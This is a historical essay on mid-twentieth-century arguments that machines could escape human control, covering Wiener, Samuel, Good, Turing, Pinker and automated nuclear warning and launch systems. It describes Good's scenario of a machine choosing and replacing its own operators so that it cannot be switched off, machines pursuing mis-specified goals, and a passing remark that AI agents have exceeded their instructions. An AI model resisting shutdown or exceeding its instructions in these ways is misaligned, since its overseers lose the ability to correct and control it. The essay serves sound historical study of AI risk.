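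The two remarks come from different talks. Turing mentioned *Erewhon* in Manchester, and the pig and the rat in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk of May 1951. In the BBC talk he explained that nobody worries about pigs and rats because people have lived with them for a long time, the animals have not grown much cleverer, and people expect to be safe for several million years. He said the new danger was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Proudfoot quotes Turing's word "remote", but his full phrase was "remote but not astronomically remote", and he added that the prospect could certainly give us anxiety.

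Proudfoot is right about Turing's tone. Turing also joked in Manchester that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, and that they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with them. He was not predicting a takeover soon. But he compared the machine with the pig and the rat to show that it was the more serious rival, so the comparison is poor evidence that he dismissed the danger. He also doubted that a power switch would settle the matter, because he expected people to feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

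In 2017, Proudfoot also relied on Turing's 1952 forecast that a computer would need at least a hundred years to pass his test, in which a judge questions a person and a machine in writing and tries to tell them apart. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute conversations with a person and a program at the same time. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. Turing's forecast was about a test with no questions barred, which is harder than five minutes of chat, but it now supports Proudfoot's case less well.

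### Why Wiener feared the users more

Wiener wrote that he had seen a new power for good and evil long before Nagasaki, and he was thinking mainly of factories. In *Cybernetics*, he called automatic machines mechanical slaves and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour accepts its conditions. He also expected the new science to help concentrate power in the hands of the unscrupulous. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh this, but in 1947 Wiener thought that hope very slight.

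Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in the newspaper Le Monde on 28 December 1948. He imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing, that would collect information on subjects such as production and markets. It would then use average human psychology to calculate how a situation would probably develop. Politics would become a game in the mathematical sense, with the state as the best-informed player. The state could then offer every other player a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation.

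Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. The volume of data was an obstacle, and predictions would not stay reliable because the rules of human affairs are incomplete and change during play. He thought such a game could be stable only if most players were ignorant enough for a skilled one to exploit, or had enough good will to leave their decisions to a few people with arbitrary powers. He wrote that Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful Leviathan was a pleasant joke compared with the state that might result.

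Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* but disagreed about what was frightening in it. He thought the real danger was that one person or group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders might even increase their control without machines, by governing through techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had conceived them. He saw no danger that the machine would take control of humanity by itself, because it was far too crude. It had less than a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose and could not yet allow for the vast range of things that people might do.

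Ashby and Dubarle both imagined a machine that plans a society. In Ashby's version the planners lose control of the machine, while in Dubarle's they use it to control everybody else. Wiener thought Dubarle's outcome was nearer. His is one of the few explicit rankings of dangers from the period, though it compares two dangers from machines and leaves out the bomb.

Wiener's argument depends on how crude the machines of 1950 were, so it shows only that human users were the nearer threat. Wiener knew this, and in the same book he compared a machine that learns to the jinni a fisherman releases from a bottle in the *Thousand and One Nights*. He warned that such a machine would be in no way obliged to decide as people would have decided. He returned to the problem in 1960, when programs that learned had begun to beat their programmers.

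### Good's intelligence explosion

Ashby and Turing had described machines that learn. In a 1959 paper quoted by lukeprog, Good went further and argued that once people had a good enough machine, they could have it design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

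John von Neumann had come close to Good's idea ten years earlier, in lectures on automata that build other automata. He proposed that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, but that above this level each machine could build a more complex one, and the process might become explosive. Good applied the idea to intelligence rather than complexity, and to the work of engineers.

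In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good described how the first such machine might come about. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but the baby's ancestors had human form for only about the last million of those years. He inferred that most of the difficulty lies in the early stages, and that the main task was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton or better for a small percentage more. They would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then advance far faster than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

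Good saw that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. That would keep the intelligence explosion going, but the most capable machine in the world would still be selfish.

I. J. Good's best-known version of the argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under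 control".

The proviso is circular, because people would be asking the machine how to control it and could rely on the answer only if the machine was already honest with them. Good gave the problem more attention in 1970, in a passage that lukeprog also quotes. Some had proposed standing ready to cut off the machine's power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest high pay for them, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", just as they should with politicians.

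In the 1960s Good expected machines to lower the risk of war, provided that there was sooner or later only one great machine, under the control of the United Nations. Several machines, he thought, might come into conflict. But he was not much worried that America and Russia might build the first two. The machines could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government, and the exclamation that follows, "Oracles of the world unite!", suggests that he was enjoying himself. He did not explain why machines built by enemies for opposite purposes would agree to merge.

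Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) quotes a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good withdrew this claim. He had written it during the Cold War, and now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. In 1962 he had expected the machines to end the rivalry between states.

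### What the arguments assumed

Even if machines can design better machines, an explosion depends on how large the gains are and how long each design takes. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50 per cent better by some measure, and each later machine does the same. The tenth successor is then about 58 times as good as the original. If the gains instead halve each time, to 25 per cent, 12.5 per cent and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 2.4 times as good as the original. If each design takes ten years, even the faster series needs a century to reach its tenth successor. Good had no measurements to show which series was more realistic.

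Good considered whether intelligence might have a ceiling. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as businesses and countries can be too large. Robert Fairthorne, an information scientist, warned him that experiments on small artificial networks may mislead people about large ones, much as small models can mislead mechanical engineers. An editor of the 1962 volume added that some problems might be so hard that even a very good machine would need a very long time to solve them. Good still thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

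Ashby had a similar difficulty with size. At one setting a second, the homeostat could have gone through all 390,625 settings in four and a half days. A machine with ten switches instead of four would have about 95 trillion settings and need three million years to go through them. The larger machine could stop at the first stable setting, but Ashby could not tell from four units how long that search would take. Minsky's objection to exhaustive search in chess also applied here. Ashby greatly underestimated the time needed when he wrote in 1948 that a synthetic brain required "little more than time and labor".

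The arguments also depended on what people would do. In Ashby's scenario, officials grant the machine its locked switches and its budget, and in Good's, the machine gets its operators because somebody follows its recommendations. Both men argued plausibly that people would depend on the machine's advice and that each concession would look sensible at the time. But neither offered evidence that a government would keep making concessions once it had begun to lose control, and a single well-timed refusal might stop the process.

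The physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere knew which quantities to compare. Nobody could make a similar calculation for a machine that designs machines, because nobody knew how a machine's ability affects the size of the next improvement. Good's date of 1978 passed without an ultraintelligent machine, so his timetable was wrong, but that does not show whether building one would lead to an intelligence explosion.

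## Can a machine defeat its makers' purposes? Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Ashby, Turing and Good wrote about machines that nobody had built. By the end of 1959 Norbert Wiener had a real example, a checkers program at IBM that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel. Wiener discussed it in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December, and the association's journal, Science, published a version of the lecture on 6 May 1960. Samuel replied in Science that September. The two men largely agreed on what the program could do, but disagreed about whether people could lose control of a machine like it.

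### Wiener's argument

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that machines could exceed some of their designers' limits, which could make them dangerous as well as effective. He rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. People took this belief to mean that a machine must always stay under human control, and that its owners could step in at any time to change its course.

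Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand everything their machines did, but he worried about how long that would take. Machines already did some tasks far faster than people, so their owners might work out what a machine had done only long after it had finished, much as a driver may see a wall too late to brake. On this argument, people can lose control of a machine because it is faster than they are, even if it is less intelligent.

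Wiener took his evidence from programs that played games. The simplest kind scored each possible move with fixed weights, so an opponent could learn its pattern of play and exploit it. A learning program also kept a record of past games, and every so often it stopped playing, worked out which weights best fitted the games it had won, and switched to those. Wiener reported that checkers programs of this kind clearly outplayed their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, though they were still poor at finishing off a beaten opponent. In his view they had escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers, and he feared far worse results from a machine that learned war in the same way.

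He then compared machines with slaves. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help him and also completely obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could be both fully intelligent and fully obedient. He supposed that clever Greek slaves in Rome had often directed their duller masters, and he expected machines to come closer to doing the same as they became more capable.

Once a machine learned, its programmer also no longer knew how it reached its conclusions. Wiener compared this with ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly but he cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Similarly, a person with his hand on the off switch may not know when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold bottles may have bankrupted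 him.

Wiener's last step was to warn that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to stop it, its makers had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener had made the same point in an essay that the editor of The New York Times requested in 1949 and then sent back. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his prediction there that machines would do what people ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do". This part of the argument applies to any automatic machine, including one that never learns.

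### How the checkers program learned

Samuel described the program in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. A complete search was as hopeless in checkers as in chess, so the program looked three to twenty moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. It then worked backwards from those scores to choose its next move, assuming that the opponent would always make the move that was worst for the program.

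The score was a weighted sum, like the ones in the CBS Western:

score = w<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>16</sub>f<sub>16</sub>

Each *f* measures one feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each *w* is the weight on that feature. A separate term counted the pieces on each side. Samuel's program, unlike the Western, changed its own weights. On its next turn, it compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the program had undervalued the earlier position, so it shifted weight towards the features that had counted in that position's favour and away from those that had counted against it. If a feature stayed at the bottom of the list long enough, the program replaced it with one of 22 in reserve.

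An invented example shows how this can reverse a decision. Suppose the program scores positions on only two features, how many more moves it has than its opponent and how many more pieces it has in the centre. It begins with a weight of 2 on the first and 1 on the second. After many games in which positions with a strong centre turn out better than their scores suggested, the weights become 1 and 4.

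| Choice | Extra moves | Extra pieces in centre | Score before learning | Score after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 4 | 1 | 2×4 + 1×1 = 9 | 1×4 + 4×1 = 8 |
| Move B | 1 | 3 | 2×1 + 1×3 = 5 | 1×1 + 4×3 = 13 |

The program now chooses B instead of A, although nobody has instructed it to favour the centre. Someone who knew only the original weights would predict the wrong move.

The real program changed its preferences far more often. To train it, Samuel had one version, Alpha, revise its weights as it played against another, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. In the first series of 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight. Two of them later regained it with the opposite sign, so a feature that had raised a position's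 score now lowered it, or the reverse. Samuel found the learning erratic, and he traced some early swings to a flaw much like a delay in a feedback loop, the same kind of fault that makes Wiener's gun overshoot its target.

According to Samuel's summary, 8 or 10 hours of playing time was enough for the program to play better than its author, slightly less than Wiener's 10 to 20. The test games offer a rough check on both figures. A game averaged 68 moves, and the program usually took no more than about 30 seconds over each, so 28 games lasted at most about 16 hours. By the end of the first series, people described the program as a better-than-average player. It still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, which supports Wiener's remark about its clumsy endings.

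The paper also supports Wiener's claim about time. The computer took 7.5 milliseconds to score one position on sixteen features, so it could score up to 4,000 positions in thirty seconds. A person who spent a minute on each would need more than sixty hours to check a single move.

But Samuel still controlled the program. It regularly listed its leading features and their weights, and he could stop it and go back to an earlier version. He also kept it from changing the piece-count term, because that term defined its task. If he reversed the term's sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and more learning would only make it better at that game.

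### Samuel's reply

Samuel's reply appeared on 16 September 1960. In the passages that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints, he defended the belief Wiener had attacked. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it "which has not been put in".

Samuel argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either ones the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones the machine derived from those by following the programmer's rules. In checkers, he specified the aim of winning, and the program derived its changing preferences about the board. He expected the same to be true of much more advanced machines. Burck (1964) reported in a Fortune article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, that Samuel foresaw programs that would modify their own rules, and even machines that would design more powerful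 machines, the step on which Good's intelligence explosion depends. But Samuel insisted that no machine could do these things until people had shown it how, so its intentions would still originate with people.

Samuel concluded that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. But these are not the only options. Burck's article also describes the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who thought that genes program people at birth and that people are no more or less determinate than computers. Someone with this view can still believe that the will is real, and that people get their first aims from genes and upbringing but come to want things their parents never wanted. If that is true of people, tracing a machine's aims to a programmer does not show that the programmer would approve of the aims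 it later derives.

### Does the danger need a machine with a will?

Most of Wiener's argument holds even if Samuel is right that machines have no will. The bottle factory has none, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he programmed it to do. Samuel's objection does succeed against the comparison with slaves. A slave resists his master because he has interests of his own, and a machine without any could be both highly intelligent and perfectly obedient. A weaker version of Wiener's point still holds, because an owner who cannot follow his machine's reasoning may have to accept its advice without checking it, as the officials did in Ashby's story, even if the machine has no wish to rule him.

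Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in is true in one sense. If someone ran the checkers program twice from the same start, against the same moves, it would learn the same weights both times. But that does not mean that anyone could predict the weights. The definition of π fixes its ten-thousandth digit, yet a mathematician has to calculate that digit to know it. Wiener was worried about foresight, and Samuel answered him with a claim about where the machine's behaviour comes from. Both can be right, and if they are, the owner of a fast machine still has the problem of foreseeing what it will do.

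Wiener overstated what Samuel's checkers program showed. Samuel could not predict the program's play, but he could always switch it off, and he could lose only a game. The program showed that a learning machine can surprise its maker. To show that a machine can also defeat its maker's purposes, Wiener needed a case in which it acts on something valuable and finishes before anyone can intervene. His bottle factory meets both conditions, but it was a hypothetical example.

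The two men agreed more on who is to blame when a machine goes wrong. Samuel told Fortune that the limitations of the computer lie in man. When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether machines might get the upper hand, he said they might if people were not realistic about them, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". But Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declared the technology no threat to man, whereas Wiener thought people's mistakes made it one.

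Samuel's other argument did address control. He thought that people must understand intelligence better than a machine does in order to build that machine, and that their control would grow with their understanding. His own program is evidence against this. He did not know the right weights, or even which features should count for a player and which against. He admitted that he had been unable to define some of the ideas that expert players seemed to use, and that he had found some of his features more or less by accident. Yet according to Burck, the program came to beat him consistently. Samuel knew how to make a program improve, and that was enough to produce a better player than he was.

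In 1964 he acknowledged an apparent exception to his view. People might one day build a network like the Perceptron but as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells are connected. Burck estimated that the parts would also cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But his own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each come to about $10 billion, less than the United States spent on reaching the Moon.

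Samuel's reason no longer holds either. Engineers found ways to let training set the strengths, or weights, of the connections in an artificial network, so they did not have to copy the brain's connections. Today's leading AI systems are networks of this kind, so the case that Samuel set aside as a remote exception has become the usual one. Engineers still supply the data and the training procedure, and in that sense nothing comes out that they did not put in, but they know much less than Samuel did about what each weight does.

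### Samuel's verdict in 1981

In March 1981 Samuel sent P. R. Masani, the mathematician editing Wiener's collected works, comments on Wiener's early paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery". Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed but accused Wiener of having later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He regretted that Wiener, who had died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified. In his covering letter, Samuel admitted that he had found it very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review.

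The early paper had said that the dangers of machines came from human stupidity and shortcomings, not from any independent will. In 1981 Samuel thought this was still valid, though he conceded that Wiener had based it on a belief that computers would always be far simpler than the brain, and that the gap had since narrowed. In another draft he wrote that Wiener's obsession would have grown much stronger if he had foreseen the latest chips. He also complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

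Samuel had good grounds for saying that computers had done far more good than harm by 1981. But this is weak evidence against Wiener's 1960 article, which was about learning machines that control something important, and very few of those existed in 1981. Freethink similarly objects that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. Wiener set no date for a disaster, however, so the passing years could neither prove him wrong nor count in his favour. The only dated forecast in his article came from friends of his, who expected a machine to play master chess within 10 to 25 years. In 1983, just inside that limit, the United States Chess Federation gave the title of master to a computer called Belle.

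### Pinker's restatement and a reply

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker made a fuller case against the fear of machines. He described intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else. People want to dominate their rivals because they are products of natural selection, which is a competition, but an intelligent machine need not have that desire. Pinker goes further than Samuel, who denied that machines have a will, by explaining why people tend to expect one. His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine would seek power just because it was clever.

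Pinker also thought that Wiener's other worry, about a machine that takes its instructions too literally, was self-refuting. For it to come true, people would have to be brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge of the world without testing it. The machine would have to be clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to see what its instructions meant. Pinker wrote that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends.

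This does not fit well with his first argument. If goals are separate from intelligence, greater intelligence makes a machine better at pursuing whatever goal it has, including a mistaken one. The machine might understand what its makers meant, but it would act on that understanding only if they had made this part of its goal. A con man, for example, understands what his victims want and uses that knowledge to rob them. If Samuel had reversed the sign on the piece count by mistake, his program would have become steadily better at giving its pieces away, and being able to recognise that he wanted it to win would not have corrected the sign. Pinker could answer that engineers will build respect for people's intentions into the goal from the start. Perhaps they will, but to do so they will have to solve the problem that Wiener described.

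Pinker based part of his case on the state of the technology. He wrote that AI systems could handle only narrow, well-defined problems, which is no longer true. He also wrote that without human cooperation even a superintelligent system would be "an impotent brain in a vat". That is still true of a machine that nobody connects to anything, but people now routinely give AI agents access to computers and networks, and some agents have already exceeded their instructions.

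Pinker had better evidence that societies learn to make machines safe. Death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credited governments and engineers, who studied accident statistics and changed rules and designs in response. This is feedback in Wiener's sense, and it gives good reason to expect people to correct many of the faults in AI systems too. But it relies on data from past accidents, so it works only when accidents are frequent enough to count and small enough to survive. Wiener warned about a machine that could complete its first serious mistake before anyone had the data to stop it.

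## What if the machine controls the bomb?

Wiener's bottle factory could ruin only its owner, but in the same 1960 article he also described a machine that could destroy a country because it decided when to launch nuclear missiles. With such a machine, the weapons-centred and autonomy-centred views apply to the same catastrophe. The warheads would kill people because the machine did something its makers had not foreseen.

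Wiener had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the war, so he knew how closely automatic control and weapons were connected. In early 1947 The Atlantic Monthly published his reply to a researcher at an aircraft company, who had asked for a copy of a wartime paper to use in work on guided missiles. Wiener refused because he objected to the people who would own the missiles. He wrote that guided missiles could only serve to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists.

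By 1960 Wiener thought it quite likely that learning machines would "program the pushing of the button" in a push-button war. He added that automatic devices that did not learn were probably already in use.

The nearest thing to such a device in public view was SAGE, the US Air Force's computerised air defence, which began operating in 1958. Radars sent readings over telephone lines to a computer with some 50,000 vacuum tubes, and the computer worked out each aircraft's track. An officer at a screen chose a target and a weapon. The computer then calculated the course and could steer a fighter through its autopilot, or guide a Bomarc, an unmanned missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. A computer could already guide a nuclear weapon, then, but only against aircraft and only after a person had picked the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Is There a Defense Against the ICBM?*, written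 before SAGE had proved itself even against bombers, sketched a defence in which a similar computer would fire at incoming missiles. The plan assumed that no tube would burn out and that the computer would make no false calculations.

### Training for a war that nobody has fought

Samuel's program learned checkers by playing it. A machine that learned nuclear war the same way would need the results of many nuclear wars, and Wiener pointed out that humanity would probably be wiped out before there were enough of them to learn from. Weapons were also changing so fast that lessons from one war would be out of date by the next. The machine would therefore have to train on war games, as staff officers do.

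War games are only as good as the people who design them. In an interview with U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, a month before he died, Wiener said that there were no experts in atomic war, because an expert needs experience and nobody had any. He called the tendency to program such games with artificial measures of success "top-level foolishness". In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), he added that hunger, disease and other secondary effects of an atomic war might well kill more people than the explosions and immediate fallout, but that the size of these effects was a matter of conjecture. He suspected that the estimates would be too low, because if a war was bound to destroy both sides, generals and admirals would lose much of their purpose and missile companies would lose an ideal market.

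Somebody also has to define victory for the machine. The rules of checkers define it, but war has no such rules. Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine trained on a poor definition might win "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifice national survival.

An invented war game shows how this could happen. Blue and Red each have 200 million people. In a border crisis, Blue's machine can either fire all its missiles at the first sign of an attack or hold its fire and accept a local defeat. The game's designers estimate the deaths on each side, in millions, and try two ways of scoring the result.

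| Blue's policy | Blue dead | Red dead | Score if points = Red dead − Blue dead | Score if points = −Blue dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | 120 | 150 | +30 | −120 |
| Hold fire | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

If the score is the difference between the two death tolls, firing at once counts as a victory and holding fire as a defeat, so training will push the machine towards firing even though this would kill 60 per cent of Blue's own people. If the score counts only Blue's dead, the machine will hold its fire.

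Even a sensible scoring rule fails if the estimates are wrong. Suppose the designers believe that a sudden attack would destroy most of Red's missiles on the ground, and so estimate Blue's losses from firing at 1 million people instead of 120 million. The machine would then fire under both rules. Samuel could correct bad weights after the next game, but Blue would discover this mistake only after losing 120 million people. Researchers have since tested language models in simulated crises, which depend on the same kind of guesswork.

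Wiener did not object to every military use of computers. He told *U.S. News & World Report* that people were asking for machines to tell them when to push the button. He said they instead needed machines that could work out what would happen if they pushed it in many different circumstances, and tell them when not to. He also wanted people to be able to step in. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that he would not care to ride in a car that steered itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking over.

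Many people at the time trusted "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of bursting. Wiener thought these were useful against dangers that somebody had already recognised, but of very little value against others. Blue's machine, for example, follows its scoring rule correctly, so a device that detects breakdowns would not stop it.

Wiener suspected that officials might want to hand over the decision anyway, to avoid blame. Some members of a firing squad receive blank cartridges, so that no one has to feel sure of having killed the prisoner. Wiener expected the official who pushed the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience in a similar way, by placing the responsibility on his superiors or on a machine that seemed objective.

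Wiener wrote a lot about atomic war in the book, but he called overpopulation "by far the most serious danger confronting mankind at the moment". He gave this ranking in a single clause, in a passage on medicine.

### The minutes left for a decision

The main reason to automate was lack of time. In 1954, analysts at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, considered how bomber bases might survive a missile attack. According to RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, improved radars near the targets would give two and a half to three minutes' warning, which "would barely permit even prayer".

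In 1955 John von Neumann wrote about two ways a country could run out of time to defend itself. His short essay "Defense in Atomic War" concerned the need to counter an attack almost instantly. *Can We Survive Technology?*, published the same year, recalled the saying that a British admiral in the First World War could lose the empire in an afternoon. The navies of that time had been fairly safe from technical surprises, but von Neumann feared that with nuclear weapons even a minor invention could decide a war before the other side had devised a countermeasure. Faster computers do little to solve this second problem, since engineers still have to invent the countermeasure, but they help much more when the defence already exists and someone has only minutes to use it.

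Radars in the far north and satellites later lengthened the warning time. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the warning from American satellites at 25 to 30 minutes for missiles not launched from submarines. If officers took eight minutes to judge whether an attack was real, and passing on the order and firing took another five, the president would have 12 to 17 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes, which under the same assumptions would leave the president no time to decide.

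The United States kept many of its missiles in silos at known locations, where an attack might destroy them before they could be used. This made launch on warning attractive. By 1979 American planners had added such an option to the nuclear war plan. William Odom, an Army officer on President Carter's White House staff, objected in a memorandum that the warning systems were not good enough to justify firing missiles on electronic evidence (National Security Archive, 2019). President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning nevertheless kept the option open, to keep Moscow uncertain about what the Americans would do. Computer scientists later campaigned against the policy.

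Governments could also gain time by changing their weapons. A submarine at sea does not have to launch its missiles within minutes, because the enemy does not know where it is. RAND's 1959 memorandum *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* called for a control system that could survive an attack and for "positive signals", meaning that forces attack only on an explicit order and take silence as an instruction to stop. With both, a government can wait to see whether reported warheads are real. The pressure to automate therefore came partly from choices about which missiles to build and where to put them.

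### Lem's strategic brains and Kahn's Doomsday Machine

A character in *The Investigation*, a 1959 detective novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, thinks the arms race will force governments to automate. He argues that weapons eventually reach their limit, and after that a country can gain an advantage only by improving the brains that command them. Human brains cannot be made perfect, so each side will build an electronic strategist. As in chess, a machine that looks ten moves ahead beats one that looks eight or nine ahead, so each side must keep enlarging its machine.

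Lem's character expects human control to shrink as the machine's knowledge grows. A larger machine needs more information and more resources. It will decide where to put the button, how much steel to produce and what the infantry should wear, and it will ask for money to expand. Parliaments will lose the power to decide, because the other side may take the lead while they debate the request.

This argument does not depend on a faulty scoring rule or a selfish machine like Ashby's. Unlike Ashby's story, it also explains why officials might keep making concessions. Any government that stopped would fear falling behind its rival. The comparison with chess is weaker, because the rules of chess are fixed, while a strategist who looks ten moves ahead in a war has to guess at each move, and an early mistake can make the rest worthless. Rivals can also agree to limit their weapons, as the United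 States and the Soviet Union did from the 1960s onwards. Lem gave the argument to a character in a novel, so it is uncertain evidence of his own views.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "Doomsday Machine", a device buried deep underground that could kill everyone on earth. A computer would connect it to hundreds of sensors across the United States and set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Harrison Brown had suggested in 1950 that the owners of Szilard's cobalt bomb, which could do similar damage, might lose their nerve. An enemy could not hope for this with the Doomsday Machine, because the computer would set it off automatically.

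Kahn accepted that a Doomsday Machine would deter an enemy very well, but he rejected it because, if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and do so automatically, with no chance for anyone to intervene. His objection holds even if failure is unlikely. Suppose ordinary deterrence has a 1 in 100 chance of failing each year, and the resulting war would kill 100 million people. That is an average of 1 million deaths a year. A Doomsday Machine that was ten times as reliable would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, but a failure would kill all 3 billion people alive in 1960 and leave no one to rebuild. That is an average of 3 million deaths a year.

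The Soviet Union brought a partly automatic system, Perimeter, into service in the mid-1980s. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether it could still reach the military command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Accounts differ on how much freedom the crew had. Perimeter was not a Doomsday Machine if the crew could refuse to launch, and in any case it controlled ordinary nuclear missiles.

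Perimeter also complicates the case against automation. A leader who trusts it to ensure retaliation after his death can wait out a doubtful warning, whereas a leader without it may feel he has to fire at once. Automating the response to explosions could therefore reduce the pressure to launch on warning. But this works only if the sensors do not register something else as a nuclear attack and the crew do not wrongly conclude that their commanders are dead.

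### False alarms from 1960 to 1983

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on computers to report a nuclear attack, though as far as anyone has shown, neither let a computer order one. On 5 October 1960, three weeks before CBS broadcast *The Thinking Machine*, an American warning radar in Greenland picked up what the National Security Archive describes as "echoes from the moon", and the system reported them as missiles. The echoes took about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than echoes from a missile would, but the designers had not allowed for this. By the usual account, an officer at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. He was at the United Nations in New York, which made an attack that day seem unlikely.

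NORAD later linked its sensors through computers under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon wrongly registered an object falling from space as a submarine-launched missile. According to the National Security Archive, officers then held a threat assessment conference, an emergency telephone call between the command posts.

Five weeks later, on 9 November, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Someone had let data from a simulated attack into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the President's emergency command aircraft, though the President was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. NORAD took about eight minutes to reach its assessment, and investigators spent four months testing the system to find the cause.

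A faulty computer chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD continually tested its lines by sending the other command posts messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. When the chip failed, some of the zeros became twos. Bomber crews started their engines. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that the President's command aircraft taxied into position at Andrews Air Force Base, ready for an emergency take-off. But the sensors showed nothing unusual, so commanders called off the alert. According to The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War?*, NORAD set off another false alarm on 6 June when it recreated the conditions to trace the fault.

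The most serious known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would begin a war with only five missiles and did not fully trust the system. He reported a malfunction before ground radars could confirm that nothing was coming. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

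### Did people or procedures prevent a launch?

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their October 1980 report recorded 3,703 routine missile conferences in the eighteen months to the end of June, nearly seven a day. Many followed real events, such as Soviet test launches, though later writers sometimes call them all false alarms. In 147 cases officers held a further conference to evaluate a possible threat. NORAD had never convened a missile attack conference, the highest level, which would have brought in the President.

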